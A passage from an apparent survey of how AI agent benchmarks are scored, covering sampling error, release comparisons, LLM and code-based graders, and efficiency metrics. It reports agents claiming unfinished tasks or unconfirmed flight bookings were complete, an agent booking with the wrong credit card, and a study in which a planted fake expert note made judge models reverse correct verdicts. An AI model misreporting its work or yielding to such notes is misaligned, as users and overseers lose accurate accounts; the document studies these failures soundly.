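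Li and colleagues defend the optimisation because it replaces hand-picking with explicit rules that others can inspect. A builder could keep that advantage and remove the bias, for example by drawing tasks at random within each family. Publishing every model's score on all 157 candidate tasks would also show how much the selection changed the results. Until then, the order of the models that took part in the pilot partly reflects the design. The bias could grow if a later release took its pilot ranking from an earlier leaderboard.

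### Sampling error

Claude Opus 4.6 led the April 2026 results with 70 of 105 tasks (66.7%), and GPT-5.4 came second with 67 (63.8%). Both scores would have been somewhat different on another set of similar tasks. For a random sample of tasks, the standard error of the top score is √(0.667 × 0.333 / 105), or 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way (1.96 standard errors). The gap between first and second place is only 2.9 points.

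If each model had taken a separate set of 105 tasks, the margin on the difference between their scores would be wider still, at about 13 points. But both took the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison cancels out the luck of getting a hard or easy set. The difference then depends only on the tasks that one model passed and the other failed.

The published totals limit how often the two models can have disagreed. Of the 59 tasks that separate the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 8 and GPT-5.4 failed 11. They therefore disagreed on at most 19 tasks, 11 that only Claude passed and 8 that only GPT-5.4 passed. With 19 disagreements, the margin on the difference is about 1.96 × √19 / 105, or 8 points, which is much smaller than 13 points but still far larger than the 2.9-point gap between the models.

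At the other extreme, the two models disagreed on only three tasks, and Claude won all three. That would still be weak evidence, because three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. The probability falls below 5% only with at least six disagreements, all in one model's favour. So the results don't show which of the two models is better. But the 22.9-point gap between first and last place is too large to be explained by sampling error.

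Adding tasks narrows the margin of error, but only with the square root of the number of tasks. On Kamiński and colleagues' 750 tasks, the top model's margin is 3.6 points. A larger sample does not correct bias in how the tasks were chosen.

### Comparing one release with the next

The April version of the Claw-Eval-Live website lists version 1.1 as planned for the third quarter of 2026 and version 1.2 for the fourth. It is unclear whether either came out. No results from them seem to be available, so there is not yet a known change between releases to examine.

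When a second release appears, its scores won't be directly comparable with those of the first, because a change in the mix of tasks is enough to move them. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 18 workspace repair tasks and 52 of the 87 tasks that use business services. If a new release had equally hard tasks of each kind but gave workspace repair its full 27.4% share, the same model would score about 71% instead of 67%.

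Tasks shared between releases can help separate model progress from a change in difficulty. Suppose a spring release and an autumn release each have 105 tasks, 40 of them shared, and the best model of each season scores 67% on its own release. If the spring model passed 24 of the shared tasks and the autumn model passes 32, the newer model has improved from 60% to 80% on identical work. Since its total is still only 67%, the other 65 tasks are probably harder than the ones they replaced. Running the spring model on those new tasks would measure the change in difficulty directly.

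This works only if the shared tasks are identical, including their data, time limits and graders (and the judge model, where there is one). It also assumes that the newer model hasn't seen them. Once a release is public, its tasks may end up in training data, and a gain on the shared tasks could partly reflect familiarity. Builders could keep the shared tasks private, but this would make them harder for outsiders to check. The number of shared tasks also matters, since a score of 67% on 40 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points. Builders can rerun an old model only while its developer still offers it.

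The Claw-Eval-Live roadmap lists a "refreshed task set" for version 1.1 but does not mention any tasks shared between versions. Without shared tasks or reruns of the April models, a higher top score in the next release could result from better agents, easier tasks or more repair tasks.

### Tasks generated at run time

AutoBench (2026) creates new tasks for every run. For AutoBench Agentic, announced in April 2026, language models write the task and simulate its tools. They combine ten job roles, ten business domains and ten types of task, and add complications such as tool errors, timeouts and missing inputs. The agent might act as a security analyst sorting through firewall logs, or start after a database query has failed. A group of LLM judges then scores the agent's path on eight criteria.

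Because the tasks don't exist before the run, developers can't train a model on them in advance. They could still train it on the general style of the generated tasks, or on what the judges tend to reward, so AutoBench goes too far when it concludes that its benchmark is "strictly un-gameable".

However, two runs have no tasks in common, so a model may score higher in the next run because the tasks were easier. Checking this would require rerunning older models, which outsiders can't do because the current software is closed source. The tools are also simulated, so, as with StableToolBench, nothing guarantees that an environment is consistent or that its task has a solution.

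In the April run, OpenAI's models also refused to answer between 27% and 47% of the time, which AutoBench attributes to the company's filters against copying its models. AutoBench warns that the refusals may have distorted these models' scores. With a fixed task set, anyone could repeat the same tests once the refusals were resolved.

AutoBench reports that its scores correlate strongly with those of established static benchmarks, and offers this as evidence of validity. But it also argues that those benchmarks are compromised because developers train for them. To the extent that this is true, the correlation is weaker evidence that AutoBench's own scores are valid.

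### Scoring real users' sessions

Agent Arena uses people's own work instead of prepared tasks. They give the work to an agent, whose underlying model is assigned at random. The operator, Arena, is a company known for ranking chatbots by users' votes. In one week, Agent Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 10.8% involved research. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls.

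Randomly assigning models to sessions solves the problem of changing tasks. Over thousands of sessions, each model gets about the same mix of easy and hard work, so Arena doesn't need to measure how hard each one was. If users bring harder problems next month, all the models are affected alike. Arena measures an outcome in each session and estimates how much better or worse it is, on average, with a given model than with one chosen at random from those being tested. It also gives recent sessions more weight so that the leaderboard reflects current use.

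At launch, the ranking combined five signals. Three depended on users: whether they marked a task as a success, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted the agent's attempts to fix a mistake. The other two were how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it called tools that don't exist. Users can't report problems they don't notice, and Arena found that agents sometimes present a job as complete when part of it is undone.

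Random assignment protects a comparison only if all the assigned sessions count, and two of the signals originally left some out. The recovery signal used only sessions in which a command had failed, and the correction signal used only turns in which a user had objected. A strong model probably makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, so these signals would have measured it on harder cases than a weak model. They also gave it no credit for avoiding mistakes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records fixes to both signals. Since 30 September the correction signal has covered every turn that can be judged, and since 12 October the command signal has measured failures per call, so a session without failures counts in a model's favour.

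Many models' scores shifted after the October change, although the models had not changed. Arena announced that it would recalculate old scores under the new definitions, which it can do by applying them to sessions it has already recorded. Comparisons over time should use these recalculated scores, not the ones first published.

Scores measured against the average model can also fall when a model's performance hasn't changed. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of its sessions and the average model in 60%. If better models join and raise the average to 65%, the first model's lead falls from 10 points to 5, although it works as well as before. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Arena's announcements, Arena began anchoring scores to a set of established models on 18 November, so that a rising average alone doesn't lower a model's score. These models link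 scores over time, as shared tasks link two releases of a benchmark. The anchor works only while the established models stay the same, and scores will still move if users' work changes in a way that suits some models better than others.

In the same update, Arena dropped the signal for calls to nonexistent tools because leading models now rarely make them. That is sensible for ranking current models, but overall scores from before and after the change combine different sets of signals.

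### When tests affect real systems

Live testing can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. An agent with access to real systems can cancel a booking or delete a record that someone needs.

Scoring real sessions carries a similar risk. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced on 27 October that users could connect services such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, and that the agent could then act in them. A mistake in a scored session may now send the wrong email to a real person who, unlike the user, had no say in connecting the account.

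This is a strong reason to use replay or sandboxes for any task in which an agent can send, buy, change or delete something. In Claw-Eval-Live's simulated business services, for example, an agent can update a customer record without affecting any customer. But simulations and recordings drift away from the real services. DynamicMCPBench's refresh can track that drift at little risk, because it repeats known calls on servers that cannot change records, and no agent decides what to do next.

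## How is task completion graded when there is no fixed answer?

Without a stored answer, a grader needs other evidence that the agent completed the task, such as the agent's final message, the steps it took, or the records and files it left behind. Benchmark builders also differ in how much of the grading they leave to an LLM judge, from all of it to none.

### The judge reads

In *MCP-AgentBench* by Guo, Xu and colleagues, a different benchmark from MCPAgentBench, the judge sees the user's question, a reference answer and the agent's final answer, but not the steps the agent took. If the answer contains specific outside data, the judge treats this as proof that the agent used its tools, so an agent that invents a plausible figure could benefit. The reference answer offers some protection, except on time-sensitive questions, where the reference answer dates from the day of annotation. The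 benchmark leaves out servers that store changes between queries, because resetting them makes tests harder to reproduce.

In Mo and colleagues' LiveMCPBench, the judge reads the agent's path and the tool descriptions as well as its final message. The judge checks them against the task's key points and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It is instructed to fail an agent that takes a fact, such as the coordinates of an address, from memory instead of from a tool call. This rule is sensible for data that change, because a figure from memory may be right only by luck.

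People wrote the official key points, but Mo and colleagues also had models extract them from the request alone, with instructions to add nothing unstated. On Claude Sonnet 4's paths, most judges agreed with human verdicts more often when they used the model-written lists. DeepSeek-V3, the default judge, did best with the human-written lists and agreed with people on about 80% of paths.

One plausible reason is that human-written key points can describe how to do a task as well as what it should produce. That is probably why the key points for the WeChat Reading report included the unrequested Word document. A list that only restates the request avoids this problem. If this explanation is right, new tasks may not need hand-written key points, though the evidence comes from one agent's attempts at 95 tasks.

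A judge that reads the agent's steps can still fail to notice that one is missing. In one example from Mo and colleagues, the agent created the requested file without ever obtaining the information it was supposed to contain, and the judge passed the attempt because the file existed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tries to prevent such errors with a judge prompt that separates trusted evidence, such as tool results and database changes, from the agent's own claims. The prompt tells the judge to count successful tool calls and not to rely on the agent's summary.

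Even a careful judge depends on accurate tool results. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check the final effect on the environment, and assume that the agent's trajectory and the tool descriptions reflect it well enough.

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) uses a more structured version of path reading for cases where no real database exists. Language models simulate the tools, and another model infers from the path what a database would contain after each call, recording a change only if the tool's reply indicates success. A judge then checks the inferred final state and the conversation against the outcome the scenario requires. Chuang and colleagues report over 90% agreement between their judges and human experts.

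The state is inferred to avoid the work of building a fully programmed environment, which for the AppWorld benchmark took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months. The inferred state makes a missing change easier to notice, but it adds no evidence beyond the path it was inferred from.

A tester has to rely on a judge to read the record of the agent's steps when that record is the only evidence left and no fixed rule covers the many acceptable ways to do the task. A typical case is summarising today's news using any of several search tools. The tester can't restore this morning's web to inspect it later, and a good summary has no fixed wording.

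### The judge acts

A judge with its own tools can collect evidence missing from the agent's path. It might open the file the agent claims to have written, or query the database the agent was supposed to update. Researchers call this design agent-as-a-judge.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such judges work. It contains 516 recorded attempts, labelled as successes or failures, at 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office software. For all tasks except web search, the benchmark replays the recorded actions in a fresh environment to recreate the final state. The judge then explores that environment before giving its verdict.

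The main measure is F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of real successes that it passes. A perfect judge scores 100. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75. Tools helped both models considerably, but only DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro, so Shi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them.

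The gains were largest for slide presentations, at 31 and 25 points. A list of mouse clicks shows little about how the finished slides look, and GPT-5 mini rejected two-thirds of the successful attempts when it could only read, compared with 29% when it had tools. But with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 70 to 63.

The gains were smallest on tasks that use Postgres, a database system, at 2 and 6 points. Even with tools, GPT-5 mini wrongly passed 35% of the failed database attempts and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly passed 57%. F1 scores partly hide these errors. The published error rates imply that 47 attempts succeeded and 53 failed, so a judge that passed every attempt would have an F1 of 64, not far below GPT-5 mini's 67.

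Few of these errors happen because the judge investigated too little. Shi and colleagues attribute about 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's database errors to the judge misreading a tool's output or reasoning badly from correct evidence, and only about 6% to missing tool calls.

Some of the judge's errors also depend on how strictly one reads the request. In one task, the user asked the agent to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, and the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge found the remaining copies and considered the strict reading, but passed the attempt, calling the agent's interpretation "defensible". The official label is failure, but some users would probably agree with the judge.

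An acting judge can also abandon a conclusion it has just verified. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges a false note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it. Across four judge models and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then deferred to the supposed expert and failed the attempt.

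In most of the reversals by the two Claude models in the study (67% for one and 75% for the other), the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. More tools wouldn't fix that. It is safer to hide earlier verdicts, and anything else that suggests an answer, from the judge.

*StateAct* (2026) takes this precaution with a checker built into an agent. When the agent tries to finish, the checker receives only the user's instruction and access to the machine, not the agent's steps or explanation, so a persuasive account can't affect its verdict. The checker also rejects evidence that appears only in a side file the agent created. But without a record of the steps, it can't tell whether the agent followed a required procedure, such as asking before spending money.

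A judge that can act in the environment is necessary when the decisive evidence is there and nobody can write a check for it in advance, as with a slide deck whose layout the user left open. AJ-Bench's file and database tasks don't meet this condition, because they came with scripts that check the result. The benchmark's labels came from those scripts, and in practice a tester would run them instead of using a judge.

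The environment must also persist after the attempt or be possible to rebuild. Shi and colleagues left out office tasks with unstable final states, and shopping and travel searches where prices and links change quickly, so their results are weak evidence of how well an acting judge would check a live flight price.

### Code first, then a judge

Li and colleagues use code for most of the grading in Claw-Eval-Live. The simulated business services log every read and every change, and the tester knows what data they contain. Code can therefore settle three parts of the score:

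| Part of the score | Typical weight | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 15–20% | Whether the agent consulted the right sources |
| Accuracy | 40–60% | Whether its names, figures and conclusions match the known data |
| Actions | 10–20% | Whether the required changes appear in the logs or stored files |

These ranges leave at most 35% for a judge, GPT-5.4, which scores qualities such as completeness, organisation and coherence. It receives the task, the path, a summary of the logged actions and a rubric written for that task. Scripts, not a judge, grade repair tasks on a local computer by inspecting the files, settings and running services after the agent stops.

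Each task has a score from 0 to 1, and an attempt passes at 0.80 or above. The judge can decide the result even when it controls less than half the score. Suppose code controls 70% of a task's score and the agent earns 60 of those 70 points. It then needs 20 of the judge's 30 points to pass, so a somewhat harsher judge could fail it. The judge, GPT-5.4, is also one of the models on the leaderboard. Li and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and try to limit it by using the judge only for what code can't check.

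The top score in the April 2026 results was 66.7%. Every model passed at least 72.2% of the repair tasks, but none passed more than 59.8% of the tasks that use business services. No model passed more than 22.2% of the human resources tasks, and none passed any of the four management tasks. In human resources, agents often wrote polished onboarding plans that omitted details about the employee. A grader that checked only the writing might well have passed these plans.

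Li and colleagues conclude that business work is harder for current agents than local repair. That is probably right, but the grading may explain part of the gap. A repair either works or doesn't, while on a business task an agent can also lose points for a badly organised report.

Other benchmarks use the same order of checks. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), the benchmark that Claw-Eval-Live extends, the grader combines the agent's path with the services' logs and a copy of the final files. The framework adds the grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent stops, so the agent can't find them during the task.

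*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a grader that first checks the records of simulated businesses, including orders, bookings and the total charged. It then checks the steps the agent took, because some failures don't show up in the final records. For instance, the agent may place the correct order but pay a fee before the user approves it. A model grades only what these checks don't cover, and it is told to treat the transcript as untrusted evidence and never follow instructions inside it.

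Combining code checks with a judge is hard to avoid when a task requires both a change to stored data and a piece of writing. Code can confirm that an agent updated a customer's record, but not that its note to the customer is clear.

### Code decides alone

Kamiński and colleagues score attempts in DynamicMCPBench with code instead of a judge. The code checks the agent's tool calls and their results for each required effect. An effect counts if the agent successfully called one of the listed equivalent tools with suitable inputs, or if a required value appears in a result. Extra calls don't count against the agent.

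The human study of this grader is easy to misread. The paper's abstract cites "chance-corrected agreement of 0.76" as evidence that the scoring is reliable. That figure measures how far the annotators agreed with each other on whether the grader was right. The grader itself agreed with the annotators in 74% of reviews, before any correction for chance. The published counts, from 975 reviews of one model's results, allow the correction:

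| | Annotator: pass | Annotator: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 488 | 26 |
| **Grader: fail** | 230 | 231 |

The grader's agreement with the annotators is only moderate, with a kappa of 0.46. By Gwet's AC1, the related statistic used in the abstract, it is 0.51. The grader was much more likely to fail a success than to pass a failure. It had failed 230 (32%) of the 718 reviews in which the annotators saw a success, and passed 26 (10%) of the 257 in which they saw a failure.

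The annotators confirmed about 95% of the passes but only half of the fails, so a pass from this grader is strong evidence of success, while a fail provides little information. Because the study covers only one model, we can't tell whether the grader's strictness affects all models equally. It could wrongly fail an agent more often than its competitors if that agent tends to solve tasks in unusual ways.

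Kamiński and colleagues also tested an optional judge that can restore a failed effect if the agent achieved the same thing with a tool missing from the list. They gave four judge models the same 4,500 failed effects, and each model restored only 5% to 6% of them. These are single effects, not whole tasks, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the annotators' reversals. Still, it suggests that unlisted tools explain only a small part of the strictness. Unnecessary requirements, and replay errors on routes that the explorer never took, may matter more.

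Code can also compare the final records directly, as τ-bench does. The benchmark in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) replays a known solution to obtain the correct final database, then compares the agent's database with it. Only seven tasks also need a check of statements in ordinary language.

Writing the checks takes the most effort in all these methods. *Veritas* (2026) has a model write them from the task and the starting environment, without a reference solution or any agent's attempt. The checker can return "pass", "fail" or no verdict. The model can still misunderstand the task, but it can't tailor the check to a particular agent's answer, and people can inspect the code before using it.

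If the same attempt must always receive the same verdict, it must be graded by code alone, because an LLM judge may decide differently the second time. Grading by code alone is also the obvious choice when every model good enough to judge is also being tested.

### A missing booking under each grader

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a flight booking without taking the page snapshots that would have shown whether the booking worked. The agent then added two flights to a real calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user the booking was complete.

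Suppose an agent gives an equally fluent report about the flight to Barcelona, but the airline's database holds no reservation. The agent may never have called the booking tool. Or it may have called the tool and received a message that reported success, although the airline saved nothing. The graders differ in which of these failures they can catch:

| Grader | The agent never called the booking tool | The tool reported success, but no booking exists |
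|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the path | Can notice that the call is missing | Has no evidence of the failure |
| Judge that acts | Can look up the reservation | Can look up the reservation |
| Code first, then a judge | Detects the failure and probably fails the attempt | Detects the failure but may pass the attempt |
| Code that looks for required effects in the path | Fails the attempt | Passes the attempt |

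Judges that read an agent's tool calls do sometimes catch a missing action. In another case from the study of data leakage, an agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached. The judge marked the requirement as unmet because the tool call contained no attachment.

Claw-Eval-Live's weights explain the result of grading with code first and then a judge. Required changes typically make up 10% to 20% of the score, so an agent that misses them but does everything else perfectly scores 0.80 to 0.90 and passes. Li and colleagues also multiply the score by a penalty if the agent never called a required tool. They don't give the penalty's size, but it may explain why Claude Opus 4.6, the top model, scored 0.05 on a meeting-preparation task. The penalty presumably doesn't apply when the agent called the tool but the change was lost. A rule that every required change must be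 present to pass would catch those attempts too.

DynamicMCPBench's code has a different weakness. It treats a successful call as proof that the action took effect and never checks the airline's records. This can't matter during replay, because the agent receives stored results and nothing reaches a real airline. In live mode, a booking that the airline never recorded would count as a success if the call succeeded, unless the task also required the agent to look the booking up afterwards.

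Comparing the final database with the correct one catches both failures without a judge. But the tester must be able to read the database, and an airline is unlikely to allow that for live bookings. The best available evidence may then come from looking up the reservation in a separate call after the agent has finished.

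## How can the efficiency of a tool-call path be calculated?

Much of an agent's efficiency can be calculated without an LLM judge. The path shows how many tool calls the agent made, including failed and repeated ones, and logs record the tokens, money and time it spent, but each calculation leaves something out.

### One task, eight calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up three exchange rates and write them to a spreadsheet. The reference path has four calls, three to look up the rates and one to write them. A round is one turn of the agent's loop and may contain several calls. The lookups don't depend on each other, so the path takes two rounds, one for all three lookups and one for the write.

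The agent under test makes eight calls in eight rounds. It searches for a suitable tool, looks up the three rates, repeats one lookup exactly, sends a malformed write that fails and then a correct one, and reads the sheet back to check it.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | Calls made | 8 |
| Reference ratio | Calls in the reference path / calls made | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Redundancy score | 1 − exact duplicates / calls made | 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 |
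| Failed share | Failed calls / calls made | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Round ratio | Rounds in the reference path / rounds taken | 2/8 = 0.25 |

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these measures to grade agents on 800 financial tasks. One is the redundancy score, for which higher is better despite its name. The other, which the paper calls step efficiency, is the round ratio capped at 1, so an agent gains nothing by using fewer rounds than the reference.

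The eight-call path looks nearly perfect by its redundancy score and very poor by its round ratio. Judging each call individually gives a more sensible range, with between 50% and 75% of the calls useful. The three lookups and the correct write were necessary, and the repeat and the malformed write were wasted. The other two are debatable. The tool search was necessary if the agent couldn't already see the tools, as in LiveMCPBench, and the read-back may have been a sensible precaution. The reference ratio of 0.5 is at the bottom of the 50–75% range, so it is the best single measure of how the agent used its calls, if read as a lower bound. The round ratio is more relevant to a user waiting for the result.

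The reference ratio is only as good as the reference path. In FinTrace, three models each attempt a task, a judge picks the best path, and financial experts review it and have a model correct any faults. The resulting path should be good, but it may not be the shortest. The ratio also depends only on the number of calls, so an agent that made four calls to the wrong tool would score a perfect 1 if the reference path also had four calls.

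### Was the read-back waste?

This can't be determined from the five numbers, because all five would be the same if the agent had looked up a fourth, irrelevant currency instead of checking the sheet.

Deleting the read-back improves the reference ratio from 0.5 to 0.57 and the round ratio from 0.25 to 0.29. But it worsens the redundancy score, which falls from 0.875 to 0.857, and the failed share, which rises from 0.125 to 0.143, because the one repeat and the one failure are now each one of seven calls instead of eight. For the same reason, an agent could raise its redundancy score by adding useless calls, as long as no two were identical.

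The value of the read-back depends on how often a write reports success but saves nothing. If this never happens, the read-back is wasted. If it happens once in 20 writes, the agent makes 20 read-backs for every error it catches, which is worthwhile for a payroll but perhaps not for a rough note.

There is some evidence that checking their work helps agents succeed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for signs of verification, such as writing a test or comparing search results. Agents that checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect that an agent already close to a solution has more to check.

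*Eta Given Delta* (2026) proposes measuring efficiency more directly, by each call's marginal utility, meaning what the call contributes to passing the task. This is the right measure for the read-back check, but it can't be calculated from a single path, because the path doesn't include the same attempt without the check. A tester would have to rerun the task from just before the check and leave it out, or ask a judge to estimate the difference.

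### Repeats and failures

The redundancy score counts a call as a repeat only if its tool and inputs are identical to those of an earlier call, so an agent that asks for the rate in "EUR" and then in "euros" avoids the penalty. The 13 models in FinTrace all score between 0.906 and 1, so the measure barely distinguishes them.

Counting exact duplicates probably misses most of the wasted calls. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 paths that two Qwen3.5 models produced on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. It used a judge to help classify the calls, and found that 68% could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. In FinTrace, the same two models have redundancy scores of 1 and 0.979, so at most about 2% of their calls were exact duplicates. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide.

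Repeating the exact same call can also be useful when data change. If several minutes have passed since the first lookup, it may be good practice to repeat it just before writing to the sheet.

A failed call is easier to identify, but it isn't always the agent's fault, since a server may have timed out. Failures are also common in successful work. On two of the three benchmarks whose transcripts Kapoor and colleagues searched, agents almost never finished without a failed tool call. Benchmarks also count failures differently. *CostBench* (2025) leaves invalid calls out of its average call counts. Under that rule, the example has seven calls and a reference ratio of 0.57.

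### Calls that could run together

The round ratio combines two kinds of waste, extra calls and unnecessary waiting. An agent that made only the four reference calls, one at a time, would have a perfect reference ratio but a round ratio of 0.5. If the eight-call agent had made its three lookups together, it would have needed six rounds instead of eight, for a round ratio of 0.33.

MCPAgentBench, by Liu and colleagues, has a basic completion score and a stricter score that requires an agent to run the calls in parallel or in sequence as the reference does. The eight-call path would score zero on both, since neither allows extra calls.

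In the 2025 results, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini completed between 56% and 85% of the tasks that need two independent calls, but all three scored 0 on the stricter measure because they made one call at a time. Liu and colleagues describe this as a deficit in the models. Because every OpenAI model scored 0 on every such task, the cause could also be the way the test software connected to them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem: it ran calls in parallel when the reference ran them in sequence. On everyday tasks with two calls in sequence, its score fell from 86% to 51% under the stricter measure, although it had made the right calls in the cases that accounted for the drop. If it sent the second call with correct inputs before seeing the first result, it evidently didn't need that result, and running the calls in parallel saved time. A fixed reference order can therefore penalise the faster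 path. For some tools, however, the grader compares only names, so some of those inputs may have been wrong.

### How finely the tools are cut

Call counts also depend on the design of the tools. Suppose the exchange-rate service accepts three currencies in one request. The reference path then has two calls, and an agent that behaves as before makes six: a search, a lookup, a repeat, a failed write, a successful write and a read-back. Its reference ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although it is no more wasteful, while its round ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

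Real servers differ in how much a single call can do. In the stock comparison from DynamicMCPBench, one call fetched ticker information for all three companies, but fetching their earnings took three calls. Comparing call counts is reasonable for two agents with the same tools, but an average over different servers partly measures how developers designed those servers.

CostBench reduces this problem by giving each tool an explicit cost. It has atomic tools, which do one thing, and composite tools, which combine several. It measures agents by the total cost of their paths as well as the number of calls. This works in a benchmark with invented prices, but for real tools someone has to decide what cost to assign to each call.

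### Tokens, money and time

Measuring cost in tokens or money avoids counting a large call and a small one as equal. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's cost as the cost of its tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) plus any costs of tools, memory and retries. Tokens accumulate quickly because each step's output becomes part of the next step's input.

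In the example, suppose the model's instructions take 2,000 tokens and each call adds 500 to the record. The model rereads both in every round and once more before its closing message. It reads 9,500 tokens in total on the reference path and 36,000 on the eight-call path, so twice as many calls require almost four times as much reading. Call counts understate this growth, as does the token measure in MCPAgentBench, which divides an agent's score by its output tokens and excludes the tokens the agent reads.

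GPT-5's last place on that measure reflects the order of its calls as well as the length of its reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute it to excessive "thinking" tokens, but the score they divide is the stricter one, on which GPT-5 gets nothing for any task with two independent calls.

Time matters most to users and is the hardest to measure fairly. Liu and colleagues warn that network delays and the tester's region affect their scores per minute. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of tests in parallel and consider their timings unreliable because rate limits and server load slowed some runs. The number of rounds is a rougher measure of waiting time, but it doesn't depend on the network. In experiments with four models, *TPS-Bench* (2025) found that running tools in sequence generally took more time and tokens than running them in parallel.

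### Score per attempt and per token

Several benchmarks divide the score by a cost to get a single figure. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, do this for 138 long tasks, grouped into 32 scenarios that take about 90 tool calls each on average:

attempt efficiency = average score / average number of attempts

token efficiency = average score / average tokens per scenario

An attempt ends when the agent submits a result, and it can include many tool calls. If the result scores below 60%, a simulated user explains what is missing and the agent tries again. GPT-5.2 has the highest attempt efficiency, at 56.5 / 1.46 = 38.7, but it took 89 rounds of tool calls per scenario, compared with 37 for Grok-4.1-Fast. All the models average between 1.46 and 1.79 attempts, so dividing the score by attempts leaves their order almost unchanged.

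Token efficiency varies much more. Li and colleagues print it as a percentage, but it is really a number of score points per million tokens. Four of the nine models show the difficulty (the last column divides the published scores by the rounded token counts):

| Model | Score (%) | Tokens per scenario (millions) | Points per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 44.3 | 1.2 | 36.9 |
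| Claude-4.5-Opus | 47.7 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| Qwen-3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 27.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 3.4 | 16.6 |

By this measure, Qwen is more efficient than GPT-5.2, although its score is less than half as high. Someone who needs the work done would rarely consider Qwen the more efficient model. It is also a poor choice for someone on a tight budget, since Grok scores 17 points higher with the same number of tokens.

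### Cost per solved task

Money spent per success is easier to interpret. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a model m and a problem p as

v(m, p) = C / R

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1/R. An agent that costs 4 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time therefore costs 5 cents per solved task. A cheaper agent that costs 1 cent and succeeds 10% of the time costs 10 cents. If an agent never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

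Erol and colleagues calculate the cost per solved task separately for each problem, because averaging across problems first can hide failures. *TPS-Bench* reports a cost of $0.052 for GPT-4o and $0.138 per solved task, which fits an average cost divided by an overall completion rate of about 38%. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, dividing the averages suggests that it needs an average of two attempts per solution, but no number of attempts would solve the second half. Agents repeatedly fail the same tasks in DynamicMCPBench, which suggests that this is a practical problem. Erol and colleagues keep the cost finite by including a human expert as an alternative, so a problem that no model can solve costs whatever the expert charges.

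The formula also assumes that recognising a success costs nothing and that a failed attempt wastes only its tokens. Neither assumption holds for an agent that changes real records. Kapoor and colleagues found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights, a mistake that trying again would not undo.

### Accuracy and cost on one chart

Yang and colleagues argue that efficiency means little unless the agent does the job acceptably. They recommend comparing accuracy at equal cost, or cost at equal accuracy. A chart of accuracy against cost allows both comparisons.

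Kapoor and colleagues drew such charts for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and also varied the harness. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. A common testing system recorded tokens and costs for every run, so the results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers.

Each chart has a line, called the Pareto frontier, through the agents that offer the best accuracy at each cost. The line runs straight from one agent to the next because a user can split tasks between two agents at random. Suppose one agent scores 30% for $10 and another scores 50% for $110. Sending half the tasks to each gives 40% for $60 on average, so a third agent that scores 35% for $60 is worse than splitting the tasks. The line starts at zero because a user can choose not to run an agent.

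The chart also shows information that is lost when score and cost are merged into one figure. Score per dollar is the slope of a straight line from zero to an agent's point, and the agent with the steepest slope is the first one on the frontier. Cost per solved task, calculated from the same averages, is the inverse of that slope, so it is lowest for the same agent. Neither figure shows which other agents are on the frontier, where they cost more per success but solve more tasks. In the AgencyBench results, with tokens in place of dollars, the frontier consists of Grok-4.1-Fast, Claude-4.5-Opus and GPT-5.2, and Qwen lies far below it.

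Averaging efficiency into an overall score can reward an agent for doing very little. FinTrace's overall score is the mean of nine measures, including step efficiency and redundancy. Qwen-3.5-9B scores a perfect 1 on both, apparently because it called few tools or the wrong ones. It comes last overall with 0.412, and more than half of that (0.222) comes from those two measures.

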